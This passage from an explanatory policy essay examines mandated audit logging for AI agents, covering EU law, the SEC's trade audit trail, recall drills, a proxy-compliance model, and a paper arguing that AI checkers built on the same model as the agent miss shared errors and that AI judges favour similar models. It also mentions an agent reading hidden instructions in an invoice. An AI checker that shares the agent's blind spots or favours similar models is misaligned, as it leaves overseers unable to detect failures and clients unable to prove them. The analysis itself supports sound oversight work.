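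The AI Act requires both logging and incident reporting for high-risk systems. Since 11 September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required makers of digital products to report severe incidents and security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. But Kainan and Hershman note that this law does not specify a log of an agent's session, so a developer might have to report an incident that it cannot explain from its own records.

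### A record of every trade

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full account. One difficulty was that each exchange and broker had its own records, like the travel company, hotel group and payment company in the earlier booking example.

In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options and links them across firms. The first contractor missed the planned start in November 2017, and the exchanges replaced it in 2019. Brokers began reporting trades in 2020, and the part that identifies customers was not fully in use until 2024, 14 years after the 2010 flash crash.

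The SEC estimated in 2016 that the industry would spend about $2.4 billion to set up the system and $1.7 billion a year to comply with it. Most of that was what brokers would spend to prepare and send their data. The central database cost less to run, but its budget had reached nearly $250 million a year by 2024. Exchanges and brokers also fought over who should pay, a predictable dispute over a system that benefits the whole market. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for dividing the bill.

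Regulators use the data, including to investigate insider trading. SEC staff also drew on it for their report on the frenzied trading in GameStop shares in January 2021. Even with a complete record, staff still had to analyse the data and agree on what it meant, and the report came out in October, about nine months later. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much misconduct the system has deterred, so it is hard to say whether it was worth the cost.

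Share trading is also easier to record than the work of AI agents. An order has a price, a quantity and a time, and the law already required brokers to keep records of it. An agent's task might involve free text, changing tools and several companies' software. A central database of all agent activity would probably be slower to build and harder to justify. A smaller requirement, such as passing a shared task identifier from one firm's agent to the next, would let investigators connect the records when needed without collecting them all in advance.

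### Prescribed formats and timed drills

A mandate can specify what a log looks like or what a firm must be able to do with it. Food regulators have tried both. The USDA Economic Research Service describes a fruit producer that had to use a particular lot size (the number of items tracked as one unit). The producer ended up with a complicated tracing system that did not fit how it packed and shipped fruit. A meat processor, by contrast, worked with regulators on a way to test smaller batches, and afterwards had to destroy much less meat when it found contamination.

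The alternative is a performance standard, such as a time limit on a mock recall, in which an auditor names a product and the company has to find every affected item. The inspection company Société Générale de Surveillance gives many of its clients two hours. A company with precise records might withdraw only a few boxes, while one with less precise records might withdraw everything it made that week. Both can meet a standard that requires only the fast removal of unsafe food.

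An auditor could choose 20 of an AI agent's payments at random from the past six months and give the firm two hours to reconstruct them. The firm would have to show who gave each instruction, which bank details the agent received, who approved the amount and which model version was running. The pass mark needs to be set carefully, as the table shows.

| Share of payments the firm can reconstruct | Chance of passing if all 20 must succeed | Chance of passing if one may fail |
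|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 7% |
| 95% | 36% | 74% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |

Demanding a perfect score would fail a firm with excellent records almost one time in five. Allowing one failure would nearly remove that problem and still catch most firms with serious gaps.

A prescribed format rewards a firm for filling in the required fields, whether or not anyone uses them. But software can easily check records in such a format, and insurers and researchers can pool records from different firms. A format can also require fields that firms tend to leave out. The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls for a record of the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome whenever an agent proactively takes a security-critical action. A firm that recorded those fields could show who approved the payment in the invoice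 case.

A record can be valid without showing how an agent reached its decision. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement that links an agent's sessions to their result, such as a change to a program or a decision on a customer's request. In one of their examples, a support agent refuses a refund. The statement must include the order, the outcome and the party accountable for the support platform, but the session log and a human reviewer are optional. A firm could therefore hold a valid statement that its agent refused the refund and still be unable to show how the agent reached that decision. Kainan and Hershman state that a signature does not prove that the contents are true or complete. They describe a design and report no results from using it.

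A drill rewards firms for being able to answer questions. It lets each firm choose the cheapest method, and it tests whether staff can find and read the records, which OpenAI had trouble doing. But firms will prepare for the questions they expect, so the auditor has to vary them. A firm could also pass with good records of its own part of a task and still be unable to connect them to its partners' records. It is also unclear who should run the drills, because Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the technical expertise to supervise agents, and a firm that pays its own auditor may get an easy test.

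Regulators could require all firms to log a small set of common fields, so that records connect across firms, and use drills to test everything else. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a set that includes an identifier, a time, the person or system that acted and the type of event. Each industry could then add its own requirements, such as a recorded approval before any high-risk system goes live.

### Compliance on paper

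One objection to mandates is that firms will satisfy the rule without reducing harm. Kwon and Johnson's health-care study gives this some support, since it found that security investment brought less benefit when an outside requirement prompted it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a likely example under the AI Act, in which teams asked to prove that people oversee a system point to an organisation chart. Real evidence would include the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

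Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, offer a model of how this can happen even when everyone acts rationally:

1. A developer chooses how auditable to make its system, t, and how much effort to put into reducing harm, e.
2. A deployer buys the system only if t reaches a required minimum. It then chooses how closely to monitor the system, m.
3. If harm occurs, a regulator can penalise the developer only if there is evidence.

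The chance that evidence emerges is p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where α and β measure how much auditability (t) and monitoring (m) raise it. The developer's expected penalty is λF × q × (p + Δ), where q is the chance of harm, λF is the size of the penalty, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits.

The developer stops exactly at the required minimum, because making the system more auditable would cost it money and increase its expected penalty. The deployer could make up for this by monitoring closely, but it gains little from finding a fault if it cannot afford to switch suppliers. So it monitors less, less evidence emerges, and the developer has less reason to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance: the developer meets the visible requirement but puts less effort into reducing harm than would be best for society.

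In the paper's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the developer does nothing, and the required minimum for t is 0.2. The last row of the table uses the same equations but doubles the minimum to 0.4, a case the paper does not report.

| Setting | Deployer's monitoring, m | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is costly, no independent audits | 0.03 | 37% |
| Switching is cheaper, no independent audits | 0.10 | 27% |
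| Switching is cheaper, strong independent audits | 0 | 0% |
| Switching is costly, no independent audits, minimum doubled to 0.4 | 0.02 | 25% |

In the model, doubling the minimum reduces harm slightly more than making it easier to switch, and a minimum of about 0.92 would eliminate the harm. The model therefore supports a demanding mandate, as long as the requirement makes evidence more likely to emerge. If a regulator counted documents instead, a higher minimum would only produce more documents. A requirement to pass random drills is closer to the model's definition of auditability than a requirement to hold a logging policy.

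Burnat and Davidson chose illustrative numbers for their model, which has only one developer. They find that independent audits are the strongest single remedy. But they warn that audits can become a ritual too, since auditors and the firms they inspect may both benefit from looking rigorous. They also note that the AI Act lets the developers of some high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Records under the developer's control mainly affect t, whereas a regulator that can run its own tests raises Δ.

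Bills in the US Congress would give the government more of that independent access. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators might notice warnings that company staff miss, like those OpenAI's staff overlooked before the Hugging Face break-in. But the bills target companies that build the most advanced models, so they would do little about a bank or a car rental company that keeps poor records of the agents it uses.

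### Small firms and private data

Much of the cost of logging is fixed, which favours large firms. If a system costs $30,000 a year regardless of use, a firm whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a year pays $30 per task, while a firm whose agents complete a million pays three cents. A strict mandate could push small firms out of the market or stop them from using agents that would otherwise be worthwhile.

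Legislators often respond with exemptions or lighter rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the 2026 amendment eased requirements for certain categories of business. But a small firm's agent can do serious harm, and small firms are the most likely to be unable to pay damages, so an exemption can remove the duty to log where liability is weakest. Basing the duty on what the agent can do would be better. A three-person company whose agent can move $1,000,000 would have to keep approval and payment records, while a large company whose agent only drafts internal memos might not.

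Article 12 places the logging duty for high-risk systems on developers, which also spreads the fixed cost, because a developer can build the logging function once for all its customers. To test how much work that might take, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small program that adds audit records to common AI tools. A developer can attach it to a model's training with a few lines of code, and a separate command lets managers record approvals without changing the software. The program is a demonstration with no figures from a working business, and it lacks the access controls and encryption a real system would need.

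Privacy law already gives firms reasons both to keep logs and to limit them, and a mandate makes this conflict harder to avoid because firms can no longer choose to record nothing. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible and recording who looks at the logs. One method is to store a hash of a text, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters it. In the invoice case, the firm could use a hash to check whether the supplier's copy matched the invoice its agent had read. But if nobody had kept a copy, the firm could not recover any hidden instructions from the hash.

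The Consolidated Audit Trail shows that a mandate can become less intrusive. In 2025, after years of objections, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. Regulators can still link a customer's trades through a coded identifier and ask the broker for a name when they need one. Logs of AI agents could separate identities from actions in the same way, although free text in the logs often reveals who someone is.

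### Errors that the agent and its checker share

Even a complete trace is useful only if someone can recognise the mistake in it. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, argues that better logs cannot solve this when the agent and its checker run on the same AI model. The paper concerns professional services such as law and auditing, where a firm promises to pay if its AI-assisted work fails. The promise means little unless the client can prove the failure. Bauer writes the chance of proving it as:

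θ_eff = θ₀ × (1 − ξκ)

θ₀ is the chance of proof with an independent checker. κ is the share of errors that AI models have in common, and ξ measures how far the checker relies on the same model as the agent. Better logs raise θ₀ but do not change the part in brackets.

Suppose θ₀ is 80%, κ is 60% and ξ is 50%. The client then has a 56% chance of proving a failure. Perfect logs would raise that to 70%, an independent checker with the original logs would raise it to 80%, and both together would raise it to 100%. In this example, changing the checker helps more than improving the logs.

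Bauer takes the 60% from research by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Bauer treats the figure as a rough guide. Bauer also cites research finding that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Bauer expects the problem to grow, because better models make fewer random errors and more often share the ones that remain. The paper proposes a rule that the checker must not share its underlying model, training data or supplier with the agent. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, which could gain from such a rule.

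Bauer excludes checks with a definite answer from the argument, such as comparing payments with an independent ledger. If the agent in the invoice case misread an account number, a simple program could catch the error by comparing the number in the payment log with the one in the supplier's contract, even if another AI model would have misread it too. Many of the most damaging things agents do, such as moving money or deleting files, can be checked this way, but only if the firm has recorded the action in enough detail.

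The objection is stronger for work that requires judgement, such as legal advice. Even there, logs let a firm re-examine a trace later, a benefit the formula leaves out. If an agent and its checker both overlook a flaw in a contract today, a lawyer or a different kind of model may find it next year, when a client complains. But the firm must still have the trace, and the AI Act's minimum retention period of six months might not be long enough.
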